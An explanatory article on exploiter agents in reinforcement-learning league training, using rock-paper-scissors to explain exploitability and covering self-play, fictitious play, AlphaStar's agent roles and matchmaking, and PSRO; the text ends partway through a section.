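# Exploiter agents in league training as a way to find an agent's weaknesses

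## What exploiter agents are and why self-play alone misses weaknesses

League training is a way to train game-playing programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program (an agent) acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of it. In a two-player game, what an agent learns depends heavily on its opponents. A league supplies a growing set of opponents, made up of agents that are still learning and frozen players, which are saved copies whose parameters no longer change. Main agents train to beat everyone in the league, and the developers keep a main agent at the end. Exploiters train to beat particular opponents and need not play well against the rest. The best-known league produced AlphaStar, which in 2019 reached Grandmaster, the highest rank for human players of the strategy game StarCraft II.

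An exploiter earns reward only from games against its target, so its wins point to the target's weaknesses. Suppose an exploiter learns to win nine games in ten against a main agent that beats every other opponent. The exploiter may be a poor player in general, but its games still reveal a weakness that it can keep exploiting until the main agent learns a counter. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares this to practising with a friend who tries to expose your flaws and cares little about beating anyone else.

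*Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version, in which the exploiter plays against a single frozen copy of the main agent. Freezing the target makes the exploiter's task much easier, because an opponent that never changes is part of the environment, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train against it.

An agent can play millions of games against itself and still have such weaknesses. Explaining why requires a few terms from game theory, which can be defined using rock-paper-scissors.

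### The terms, in rock-paper-scissors

A win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Each entry below is the score of the player who chose the move on the left.

| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A *policy*, or strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation a player can face. Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so a policy is three probabilities. For example, an agent might play rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%.

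A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Against this agent, always playing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game. Always playing rock scores 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and always playing scissors scores 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. A mixture of moves can't score higher than the best single move, so the best response is to play paper every time.

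A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Here both players choose each move a third of the time. The score that results is the *value* of the game, in this case 0. *Exploitability* is how much a best response gains beyond that value. Writing $u(\sigma,\pi)$ for the average score of policy $\sigma$ against policy $\pi$, and $v$ for the value,

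$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma,\pi) - v .$$

The rock-heavy agent has an exploitability of 0.25. An agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, and so does any other agent that always makes the same move. (Where the two seats in a game differ, as in poker, researchers average over both.)

An agent can be hard to exploit without being good at exploiting others. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move a third of the time cannot lose to anybody on average, but on average it also only ties with an opponent who always plays rock. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured the same effect in Leduc poker, a toy version of poker with six cards. A policy very close to equilibrium, playing against a badly flawed one, won only about 30% of what a best response would have won. A strong all-round opponent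 can therefore play an agent for a long time without exploiting most of its faults, which is the basic reason to train a specialist.

Strategies are *non-transitive* when they beat one another in a circle, as rock, paper and scissors do.

### Self-play and the circle

*Self-play* means training an agent on games against current or past copies of itself. In the simplest form, the agent plays only against the latest copy. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as policy $i$ playing policy $i-1$ with probability 1.

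Self-play works well when every agent can be given a rating and the higher-rated agent always wins. An agent that beats its latest copy will then beat all the earlier ones too. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out that self-play implicitly relies on this assumption, which fails in non-transitive games.

If self-play starts from the rock-heavy agent, the best response to it is to always play paper, so the next agent does that. The one after that plays scissors, the next plays rock, and the cycle repeats. Each new agent beats the one before it, so every step is an improvement by the only measure that training uses. But exploitability rises from 0.25 to 1 at the first step and stays there. Real learning algorithms shift their probabilities more gradually, but Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy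 Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that in general their policies still cycle, diverge or move chaotically.

An agent trained by self-play alone can forget how to beat its own past versions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues on the AlphaStar team compared ways of choosing opponents and measured forgetting by each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions. Plain self-play produced an agent that had a high overall rating but was more forgetful, a weakness the rating alone did not reveal.

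Such circles are most common where players move at the same time or hide information from each other, as in poker and StarCraft. In games like chess and Go, where both players see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, according to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024). But convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee that a particular network will be hard to exploit after a finite amount of training. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, a self-play program for board games, and then trained an exploiter against it. In Go, the exploiter learned to win reliably. It kept playing until the board was almost full, when the AlphaZero agent, which predicted a win with high confidence, passed and lost the count. The exploit depends on the scoring rule that computer Go programs generally use, which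 the agent had also trained under. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the game. The researchers' best guess is that self-play had produced such boards only at the very start of training, and that the agent had since forgotten how to judge them.

Self-play can miss a weakness in two ways. The agent may cycle through strategies, losing an old skill each time it learns a new one. Or its games may stop reaching the positions where it plays badly, because a copy of the agent is no more likely to steer toward them than the agent itself.

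A circle can also be hard to notice when training has produced only part of it. If a run has produced only rock and paper, paper looks simply better, and the records contain no sign of scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues make the general point that an agent that seems to lose to everything may belong to a circle whose other members have not all appeared yet. Deleting old frozen players because they look weak is therefore riskier than it seems.

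### Fictitious play

An old remedy for forgetting is *fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown introduced in 1951. Each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Fictitious self-play adapts this to learning agents by training policy $i$ against all $i-1$ earlier policies with equal weight. In practice, the system picks one of them at random as the opponent for each game.

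In rock-paper-scissors, the players still cycle through the moves in the same order, but they switch more and more slowly. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) analyses a version in which each run of a single move is one play longer than the run before: eight rocks, nine papers, ten scissors, eleven rocks, and so on. Each run makes up a shrinking share of the total, so the average settles towards one third for each move. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average converges to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves.

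That guarantee applies only to the average over all past policies, so it doesn't help a developer who keeps only the last network. In this example, the newest policy always plays a single move and has an exploitability of 1. Heinrich and Silver (2016) addressed this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* by training a second network to imitate the agent's own average behaviour.

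Fictitious play can also converge very slowly. In rock-paper-scissors, the distance from equilibrium shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Abernethy and colleagues proved that no rate of this form holds for all games. For every whole number $k \geq 2$, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ moves in which the distance shrinks only like $t^{-1/k}$. At $k=8$, the game has 76 moves, and halving the distance takes 256 times as many rounds. They designed these games to converge slowly, and nobody has shown that StarCraft behaves like one. Still, each round of fictitious play with neural networks is a whole reinforcement learning run, so even four times as many rounds adds a lot of training.

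The equal weights are a more immediate problem for someone looking for weaknesses. If a pool has 100 past policies, of which 99 always play scissors and one always plays paper, the best response is to play rock every time, which scores 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 points a game. The new agent looks nearly perfect, but it loses every game to the paper player. It met that player in only about one practice game in a hundred, and learning to beat it would have given up far more points against the other 99 than it gained. Fictitious play eventually fixes this as new rock players join the pool, but it takes 198 of them before paper becomes the best response, while a human opponent who has noticed the weakness can exploit it in one game.

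One reason Vinyals and colleagues give for abandoning the uniform average is that an agent that maximises its average score loses little by neglecting exploits, which are strong but rare counter-strategies. AlphaStar's league draws opponents according to how often they win, and the 2017 algorithm policy-space response oracles (PSRO) draws them from a solution of the game among the existing policies. Both change which known opponents the agent practises against. Neither change by itself produces a counter-strategy that nobody has played yet, so finding one requires a separate search.

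Self-play does not always need this much help. Rudolph and colleagues calculated exact exploitability in five games with hidden information, among them Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. Over 7,000 training runs, ordinary self-play algorithms that were properly tuned and had added terms to keep the policy random and its updates small did at least as well as methods based on fictitious play and PSRO, and usually better. PSRO was mostly not competitive. The results suggest that part of self-play's poor reputation comes from careless tuning, but the comparison covered only the original versions of these methods, stopped at 10 million steps, and included no league with exploiters.

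### Three jobs for an exploiter

People add exploiters to a league to give the main agent a harder curriculum, to search for its weaknesses, or to gather evidence that it is robust. These purposes are easy to confuse because the same exploiter can serve all three.

Exploiters succeed as a curriculum if the main agent ends up stronger than it would have been without them, but that agent can still have many weaknesses. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting games such as Street Fighter, tested this by training new exploiters against finished, frozen agents. Against an agent trained only in single-player mode, the new exploiter won 99% of its games. Against the agent from league training it won 94%, according to the account of the same experiment in *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026). League training had helped a little, but the agent was still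 highly exploitable. Human testers also beat the trained agents rather consistently, using only a defensive posture and some well-timed low kicks.

An exploiter searches for weaknesses in the main agent and succeeds when it wins. A win proves that a weakness exists, at least under the rules of that environment, but not that training on the weakness will improve the main agent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the main agent always plays rock, the exploiter learns to play paper, and the main agent's best response is to always play scissors. The main agent then beats this exploiter but is exactly as exploitable as before. An exploit improves the main agent only if the agent learns to counter it without forgetting how to counter other strategies, and that depends on the rest of the league.

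Evidence of robustness is the hardest of the three to get, because it requires the exploiter to fail, and an exploiter can fail even when the agent has weaknesses. A trained exploiter's score is only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better exploiter might have scored more. In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter that beat an AlphaZero agent saved after 50,000 training steps, but not the copies saved at 100,000 steps or later. Those later copies were still beatable, since even with search switched on, the trained agent could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, above level 5. The researchers think the exploiter never won a game by accident, and so had nothing to learn from. They suggest starting it from a network that has already learned from the agents' own games, rather than from random parameters.

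The same doubt applies to any league in which the exploiters do worse as training goes on. Vinyals and colleagues saw this happen with AlphaStar and took it as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. They had some independent support, since the main agents also improved against opponents held out of the league. Bairamian and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which exploiters find it increasingly hard to develop a counter-strategy, as a bottleneck that slows training. Both interpretations may be right, and the falling win rate alone is not enough to tell them apart. AlphaStar's results against people don't settle the question either. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to find a weakness and exploit it in a later game, and Vinyals and colleagues say these games did not directly measure its robustness to repeated play.

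## Building a league: the agent roles and matchmaking rules of AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings, train armies and fight. Each player can see what the other is doing only within range of their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, and an agent chooses each one from roughly $10^{26}$ possibilities. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies.

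Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve AlphaStar agents side by side for 44 days. Each of StarCraft II's three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. As they trained, the system added frozen copies of them to the league, which had produced almost 900 players by the end. Each of the twelve agents had its own 32 Google TPU chips and played 16,000 games at a time. Since nine of the twelve were exploiters, three quarters of the computing power went into agents that the team did not plan to keep.

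### Starting from human games

All twelve agents started as imitations of human players. For each race, the team trained a network to predict the next action in recorded games. The 971,000 recordings came from players in the top 22%. The team then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. Before any league training, these networks ranked above 84% of human players.

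Exploiters need this head start because reinforcement learning alone would miss most of the strategies in the game. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will handle them badly at first and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. To win with aircraft, it would have to find thousands of well-chosen actions in a row by chance. An exploiter that can't use aircraft will never discover that its target is helpless against them.

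AlphaStar's training used human data in three ways. The data set the agents' starting parameters, and a penalty then discouraged every agent from moving too far from the imitation policy. In some games, the main agents also received an extra reward for following a strategy taken at random from a human game. A strategy here means the first 20 buildings and units, plus a summary of everything the player had during the game. The team measured the effect of human data in a smaller experiment with main agents only, using Elo ratings, which are calculated from win rates. A bigger rating lead means a higher chance of winning. A bot that never acts is rated 0, and the game's built-in Elite bot is rated 603.

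| training | Elo |
|---|---|
| reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| imitation only | 936 |
| reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1020 |
| the same, with the penalty | 1400 |
| the same, with the penalty and human strategies | 1540 |

Without human data, the agent was far weaker than the built-in bot. The system also resets exploiters to the imitation policy, so each new search starts from an imitation of human play. Exploits unlike anything in the recordings are presumably much harder to reach. Smaller games can do without an imitation policy. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes a simplified league for the card game Coup in which a main exploiter starts from random parameters each time a new copy of the main agent joins the league.

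### Three roles

The roles differ in whom they play, when the system freezes a copy, and whether the agent then starts again from the imitation policy.

| | main agent | main exploiter | league exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| number per race | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| opponents | 35% self-play, 50% all frozen players, 15% forgotten players and past main exploiters | the main agents | all frozen players |
| system freezes a copy | every 2 billion steps | on beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | on beating every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
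| reset after the copy | never | always | with 25% probability |

The same step counts are the defaults in DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an independent reimplementation of these rules.

A main agent spends 35% of its games on self-play against the current main agents of all three races, so a Protoss agent also practises against the latest Terran and Zerg agents. Half of its games are against frozen players chosen by prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which favours opponents the agent has trouble beating. The remaining 15% test whether old weaknesses have returned, by matching the agent with earlier main agents it can no longer beat and with past main exploiters. If none of these opponents gives it trouble, those games go back to self-play. DI-engine looks for strong past exploiters before forgotten main agents, and anyone writing their own league also has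 to choose an order.

A main exploiter has a difficult start. It has just returned to imitating humans, and its target may have been training for weeks, so it might never win and have nothing to learn from. When its win rate against a current main agent is below 20%, it therefore spends half of its games on older copies of the main agents, mostly those near its own level. As it improves, it moves on to the current ones. (DI-engine sends it to the older copies every time its win rate is too low, not just half the time.)

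League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. They choose opponents by prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), much as main agents do, but main exploiters never train against league exploiters. A league exploiter can therefore rely on a strategy that would lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat it, as long as no player in the league can counter it yet.

Resets are meant to make the exploiters look for different attacks. An exploiter that has found one winning attack has little reason to look for another, and without a reset it could spend the rest of training adjusting that attack to each new version of the main agent. A main exploiter resets after every copy. A league exploiter has a one-in-four chance of resetting after each copy, so on average it adds four players to the league between resets. This gives it longer to develop a strategy that works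 against many opponents, but it explores fewer starting directions. The main agents never reset because they have to retain everything they have learned from playing the league.

At the stated training speed of 50,000 steps a second, 2 billion steps take about 11 hours. If every exploiter had run to its time limit, the league would have gathered about 1,000 players in 44 days, close to the actual figure. Many exploiters may therefore have joined the league without ever reaching a 70% win rate. This estimate is rough because the system trained on each game twice, and Vinyals and colleagues do not specify whether both passes count towards the limit. Someone running a league should log the reason for each freeze, to distinguish copies that reached 70% by finding a weakness from those that ran out of time after a failed or only partly successful search.

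The 70% condition is also hard for league exploiters to meet, because they have to beat *every* player at that rate, and one opponent among several hundred is enough to prevent it. As the league grows, most of their copies probably join because they reach the time limit.

Other researchers have copied this division of roles. The league in *FightLadder* had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen.

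### Prioritized fictitious self-play

Under the equal weights of fictitious play, an agent spends most of its time on opponents it already beats. PFSP weights them by the learner's win rate instead. If $A$ is the learner and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of available frozen players, the system draws opponent $B$ with probability

$$\Pr(B) = \frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])} .$$

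Writing $x$ for the learner's win rate against an opponent, the two weighting functions in AlphaStar are

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x).$$

The default, $f_{\text{hard}}$, gives the most weight to the opponents that beat the learner most often. The exponent $p$ controls how strongly it favors them.

Suppose a league has 100 frozen players. The main agent wins 95% of its games against each of 99 of them, but only 10% against the last one, an exploiter. Uniform sampling would give the exploiter 1% of the games. With $p=2$, each of the 99 has a weight of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, for a total of 0.2475, and the exploiter has a weight of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The exploiter's share is $0.81/(0.81+0.2475)$, or about 77%.

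The share falls as the main agent learns to defend itself:

| win rate against the exploiter | exploiter's weight | exploiter's share of PFSP games |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 77% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.04 | 14% |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 1% |

Nobody has to decide when the agent has practised enough against a particular exploit, because if it later forgets the defence, its win rate against the exploiter drops and the exploiter returns to the schedule. PFSP against the whole league makes up half of a main agent's games, so an opponent that takes up 77% of those games takes up about 38% of all games. A past main exploiter can also take up most of the 15% of games reserved for such players.

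The exploiter's share of PFSP games depends heavily on $p$. In the same example, it would get 15% of them with $p=1$ and 98% with $p=3$. Vinyals and colleagues describe the probabilities in their main text as proportional to the opponent's win rate, which corresponds to $p=1$, but their formal definition allows any positive $p$. DI-engine uses a setting called "squared". Two leagues that both use PFSP may therefore respond quite differently to the same exploit.

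The alternative, $f_{\text{var}}$, is largest when the learner wins half its games and falls to zero when it always wins or always loses. Main exploiters use it for their games against older copies, and so do main agents that are struggling. For instance, a newly reset exploiter might win 1% of games against the latest copy of a main agent and 50% against a much older one. Under $f_{\text{var}}$, the exploiter plays the older copy about 25 times as often. Under $f_{\text{hard}}$ with $p=2$, it would play the latest copy about four times as often as the older one and lose nearly all of those games. But $f_{\text{var}}$ would be a bad default for a main agent. In the league of 100, it would give the dangerous exploiter only 2% of the games, because the main agent loses to it too often for them to be evenly matched.

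Vinyals and colleagues explain $f_{\text{hard}}$ as an approximate way to maximise an agent's result against its worst opponent, whereas fictitious play maximises its average result. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors pool of 99 scissors players and one paper player, the best response to the average was to play rock every time, which loses to the paper player. To maximise its worst result, the learner should play rock a third of the time and scissors two thirds, which scores 1/3 of a point a game against everyone in the pool. With $p=2$, PFSP would move the learner only partly towards this mix, because the small weights on the 99 scissors players still add up. A larger $p$ would bring it closer.

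Even the learner with the best worst-case result in this pool has an exploitability of 0.67, which is what a player who always chooses rock would score against it. The pool contains no such player, and PFSP cannot add one.

Some recent systems use PFSP without exploiters. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), the learner's self-play opponents are one strong fixed agent and snapshots of the learner saved every 200 updates. This guards against forgetting, but no agent in the pool is trained specifically to beat the learner. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring PFSP: uniform sampling wastes games on opponents that are too weak or too strong for the agent to learn from. The default weighting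 reduces only the games against opponents that are too weak, while $f_{\text{var}}$ also reduces games against opponents that are too strong.

PFSP also needs up-to-date win rates. An opponent with an estimated win rate of $x=1$ has a weight of zero under $f_{\text{hard}}$, so the learner stops playing it. If training games were the only source of estimates, this estimate would stay at 1 even if the learner later forgot how to beat the opponent. AlphaStar's league had separate workers that kept playing evaluation games to supplement the estimates. A smaller league that leaves them out to save computing power could lose the protection against forgetting that PFSP is meant to provide.

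### Why main agents still need self-play

A main agent spends at least 35% of its games on self-play, even though PFSP concentrates on the hardest opponents. Vinyals and colleagues tested four ways of choosing opponents in a reduced setup with main agents only. The table gives each agent's Elo against a fixed set of test agents and its lowest win rate against past versions, averaged over training.

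| opponents | Elo | lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| half self-play, half PFSP | 1540 | 71% |
| self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
| PFSP only | 1273 | about 70% |
| fictitious self-play (uniform) | 1143 | about 70% |

Mixing self-play with practice against past players gives an agent both the strength that comes almost entirely from self-play and the resistance to forgetting that comes almost entirely from facing past players. PFSP on its own beat uniform sampling by 130 points, but by this measure it prevented forgetting no better, so its main benefit here was faster improvement. In a more detailed comparison of the same runs, PFSP also produced a less exploitable solution and a stronger population than uniform sampling.

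None of these four leagues contained an exploiter, so the comparison may understate the value of $f_{\text{hard}}$ in a full league, where the main agents have exploits to practise against.

### What the exploiters added

The most direct evidence that exploiters help comes from a comparison of three leagues. The smallest had only main agents, which split their games evenly between self-play and PFSP. The second added main exploiters, and the third also added league exploiters.

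| league | Elo of the main agents | relative population performance of the league |
|---|---|---|
| main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| with main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| with main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter helped by similar amounts. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 67% of games against the original agent under the paper's rating formula, or 76% under the approximation printed beside it. According to DeepMind, exploiters help because reinforcement learning narrows an agent's play. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so an agent practises those and neglects the rest. The neglected ones then look even less effective, although they might win with enough practice. An exploiter that masters one of them forces the main agent to account for it again.

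The experiment was much smaller than the league that produced the final AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues used one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, and stopped after 10 billion steps. At 50,000 steps a second, that is a little over two days of training, compared with 44 days for the full league. So the comparison measures what exploiters contribute early on, when main agents still have many obvious weaknesses. Their contribution may well shrink later, which would fit the declining results of the main exploiters in the full league. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found the same decline when they re-ran AlphaStar's league for ten days with less computing power, as reported in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*.

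Another reason to be careful with the Elo figures is that the test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full league, alongside 20 early main agents and 17 agents that each followed one human strategy. A main agent that had trained with league exploiters had therefore already practised against the type of opponent that made up about a third of the test set. This can't explain the gain from main exploiters, since the test set contained none.

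The larger leagues also trained more agents. Vinyals and colleagues do not report a league in which additional main agents replaced the exploiters, so some of the improvement could come from having more varied opponents. The exploiters' special objective probably explains most of it, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. Justifying giving exploiters three quarters of a training budget would require running that control.

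### Relative population performance

Elo works badly when strategies beat one another in a circle, because a single number for each player cannot express who beats whom. The relative population performance in the table above avoids this by comparing whole populations. Balduzzi and colleagues introduced it. To compare populations $P$ and $Q$, one first builds a table $M$ in which $M_{ij}$ is the result of player $i$ from $P$ against player $j$ from $Q$. One then treats choosing a player as a move in a new game. Each side picks a probability for each of its players, and a Nash equilibrium of this game gives the two mixtures $p$ and $q$. The relative population performance of $P$ is the expected result when both sides use them:

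$$v(P,Q) = \sum_{i,j} p_i \, M_{ij} \, q_j .$$

Balduzzi and colleagues score an even result as 0. Vinyals and colleagues use win rates, so for them an even result is 50%.

In rock-paper-scissors again, let $Q$ contain one player for each move, with a tie counting as half a win. A population with only a rock player scores 0%, because $Q$ always plays paper. A population with rock and paper does best by playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds of the time. $Q$ replies with paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, so the population scores 33%. Adding scissors raises the score to 50%. Each new player helps by removing a weakness that $Q$ could exploit, even though all three moves have the same average score in a round-robin.

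This also illustrates a general property that Balduzzi and colleagues proved. If one population can do everything another can by mixing its players, it performs at least as well as the other against any third population. Adding a player therefore never lowers a population's score. Copies of existing strategies leave the score unchanged, so it is useful for tracking whether a league is still growing meaningfully.

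The same property is a drawback, however, when judging the main agent. The exploiters belong to the population and can be part of its equilibrium mixture, so a league may score high because they compensate for the main agent's weaknesses, even though the main agent that the developers keep still has all of them. The rise from 6% to 62% therefore shows that the whole league became harder to exploit, while the Elo column provides the evidence about the main agents themselves.

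Vinyals and colleagues do not identify the opposing league in these comparisons, so the order of the three results is more informative than their exact size. Huang and colleagues, who name both leagues, compared their re-run of AlphaStar's league with one that used redesigned exploiters and gave its agents a way to model the opponent. In games between the two, the re-run scored 22% and the redesigned league scored 78%. The re-run's main agent won 70% of its games on average across both leagues but only 1% against its worst opponent, a weakness that the average alone would not reveal.

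The measure still has two limitations when both leagues are known. First, two populations that both contain an equilibrium strategy will tie, even if one is much better at punishing weak opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with nested sets of rock, paper and scissors players, in which the outer players win more reliably than the inner ones. All the sets tie with one another, but the outer paper player would beat an opponent who only plays rock by a larger margin than the inner one would. Second, the measure depends entirely on the players in the two populations. If neither league has discovered an attack, a weakness to it has no effect on the score.

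### Circles inside the league

Vinyals and colleagues counted sets of three players in the league that beat one another in a circle, each winning at least 70% of the time. About 3 million of these circles included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. This is partly because most of the players were exploiters, but circles also appear to have been rarer among main agents. The league's 900 players form about 121 million possible threesomes, of which roughly one in 40 was a circle. If the main agents left about 95 copies each, as their schedule implies, they formed about 3.8 million threesomes, of which one in 19,000 was a circle.

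Newer copies of the main agents consistently beat older copies and exploiters, so the main agents could almost be ranked by age. As training went on, the team also calculated the equilibrium mixture of all players in the league, which put most of its weight on recent players. For example, one player entered the mixture when it was created on day 20 and dropped out five days later, once newer agents dominated it. If the agents had been cycling through old strategies, older players would have kept returning to the mixture.

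So the exploiters appear to have done the exploring. They quickly tried different combinations of units, while the main agents changed more slowly and learned from the results. A developer can count circles in the same way in any league that stores its win rates. Many circles among the main agents probably mean that they are forgetting, while very few among the exploiters may mean that they are all finding the same weakness.

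### Tests outside the league

All the measures so far use or depend on players from league training. For a more independent check, Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 validation agents in a league without exploiters. Each followed one hand-picked strategy, such as building aircraft early or a cannon rush, in which a player builds gun towers beside the opponent's base at the start of the game. The main agents never trained against these validation agents.

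The paper's figure caption almost certainly swaps the main agents and the validation agents. According to the caption, the proportion of validation agents that beat the main agents in more than 80 of 160 games increased steadily, which would mean that the main agents got worse. But the caption also calls the result a sign of robustness, and the main text reports that the main agents performed better against the validation agents over time.

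On that reading, the main agents learned to handle more and more strategies they had not practised against. The standard was fairly low, though, because an agent only had to win just over half of its games. An agent that lost 79 of 160 games to a simple rush would pass. The validation agents learned to carry out a chosen strategy well, but none of them trained specifically to beat the final main agents. The test covers 17 human ideas and doesn't search for the best counter. Even an idea on the list could cause trouble, since Huang and colleagues found that Grandmaster players beat AlphaStar easily with strategies such as the cannon rush.

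In the final test, the agents played people on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service, which rates players by MMR, a number similar to Elo. They reached 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three ratings were at Grandmaster level and above those of 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The imitation policies had averaged 3,699, so league training added more than 2,300 points on average. No league without exploiters played on Battle.net, so these ratings don't show how much of the gain came from the exploiters.

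Each rating for the finished agents comes from only 30 games, so chance alone gives it a standard error of at least about 130 points. That is small compared with the improvement over imitation, but too large to establish that the Protoss agent was better than the Terran one. The games used four maps, and the opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but were not told when they were facing AlphaStar.

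The team had to stop testing an earlier version of AlphaStar, taken after 27 days of league training, while its rating was still rising, because its anonymity was compromised after 50 games. For the finished agents, the team spread the games over several accounts to keep them anonymous, so the ratings measure strength against opponents who were not adapting to AlphaStar.

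## Choosing what to exploit by solving the game among existing policies

AlphaStar's matchmaking weights each frozen player only by its results against the learner. A league that stores the results between all its players can also treat the choice of player as a game and solve it, as relative population performance does. The solution is the mixture of existing policies that is hardest for other existing policies to beat, and a new exploiter can train against that mixture. This is the idea behind policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

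### Double oracle

PSRO grew out of the *double oracle* algorithm. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed it for a robot that has to cross a building monitored by hidden sensors. The robot chooses a path and its opponent chooses where to put the sensors. Solving this game directly is slow, but once the probability of each sensor placement is fixed, finding the best path is a shortest-path problem, which a computer can solve quickly. An oracle is a routine that finds such a best response, and the algorithm uses one for each player.

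When both players have the same options, they can share one population of policies, and the algorithm has four steps:

1. Fill in a payoff table with the result of every policy in the population against every other.
2. Solve the table for a Nash equilibrium, which gives each existing policy a probability.
3. Find a best response to this mixture among all the policies in the full game.
4. Stop if the response scores no more than the value of the game. Otherwise, add it to the population and go back to step 1.

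The amount by which the response's expected payoff exceeds the value of the game can be called the *response gain*. If the response is the best one possible, the response gain equals the exploitability of the mixture.

Starting from rock alone, the algorithm takes three rounds:

| round | population | equilibrium mixture | best response | response gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | always rock | paper | 1 |
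| 2 | rock, paper | always paper | scissors | 1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | nothing does better than tie | 0 |

In round 2, rock gets no weight because paper beats it. But double oracle, unlike simple self-play, keeps rock in the table, so the solver gives rock weight again once the table also includes scissors. The solver then finds the exact equilibrium, which fictitious play only approaches.

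Rock-paper-scissors is a bad case for double oracle because the algorithm has to add every strategy before it can stop. The method saves time when the equilibrium needs only a few of the available strategies. In one of McMahan and colleagues' examples, the opponent could place a sensor at any of four locations, facing any of eight directions. Four of these 32 placements received 99% of the probability. Across their tests, the algorithm needed between 14 and 47 rounds. With 328 possible placements, it took 8.4 seconds, while solving the game directly took 104 seconds.

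### Replacing the oracle with reinforcement learning

No routine can calculate an exact best response in a game like StarCraft. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained the response by reinforcement learning, in an algorithm called PSRO. It starts with a policy that acts at random. In each round, it trains a new network as an exploiter against opponents drawn from the current mixture of frozen policies, then freezes the network and adds it to the population. It then plays games between the new policy and the existing ones to fill in the missing entries of the table.

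PSRO also lets developers choose the rule that turns the table into a mixture. Putting all the weight on the newest frozen policy gives the simplest form of self-play, equal weights give fictitious play, and a Nash equilibrium gives double oracle. Developers can use one rule to pick training opponents and another to judge the population afterwards, and *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) includes this distinction in its description of the loop.

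Lanctot and colleagues point out that a response trained only against the equilibrium learns nothing about parts of the game that no equilibrium policy reaches. Their own rules therefore guarantee every policy a minimum share of the games. In Leduc poker, they got closest to equilibrium by spreading 40% of the probability evenly, so that in a population of ten each policy had at least 4%.

### A strategy the search misses

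Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth strategy that scored 0.5 against each of the other three, tied with itself, and was hard to learn, like winning with aircraft in StarCraft.

With exact best responses, the first two rounds would go as before, because paper against rock and scissors against paper each score 1, more than the fourth strategy would score. In round 3, only the fourth strategy would gain anything against the equal mixture. It would join the population and, because it beats every other member, get all the weight in the next solution. Nothing beats it, so the algorithm would stop there with the correct equilibrium.

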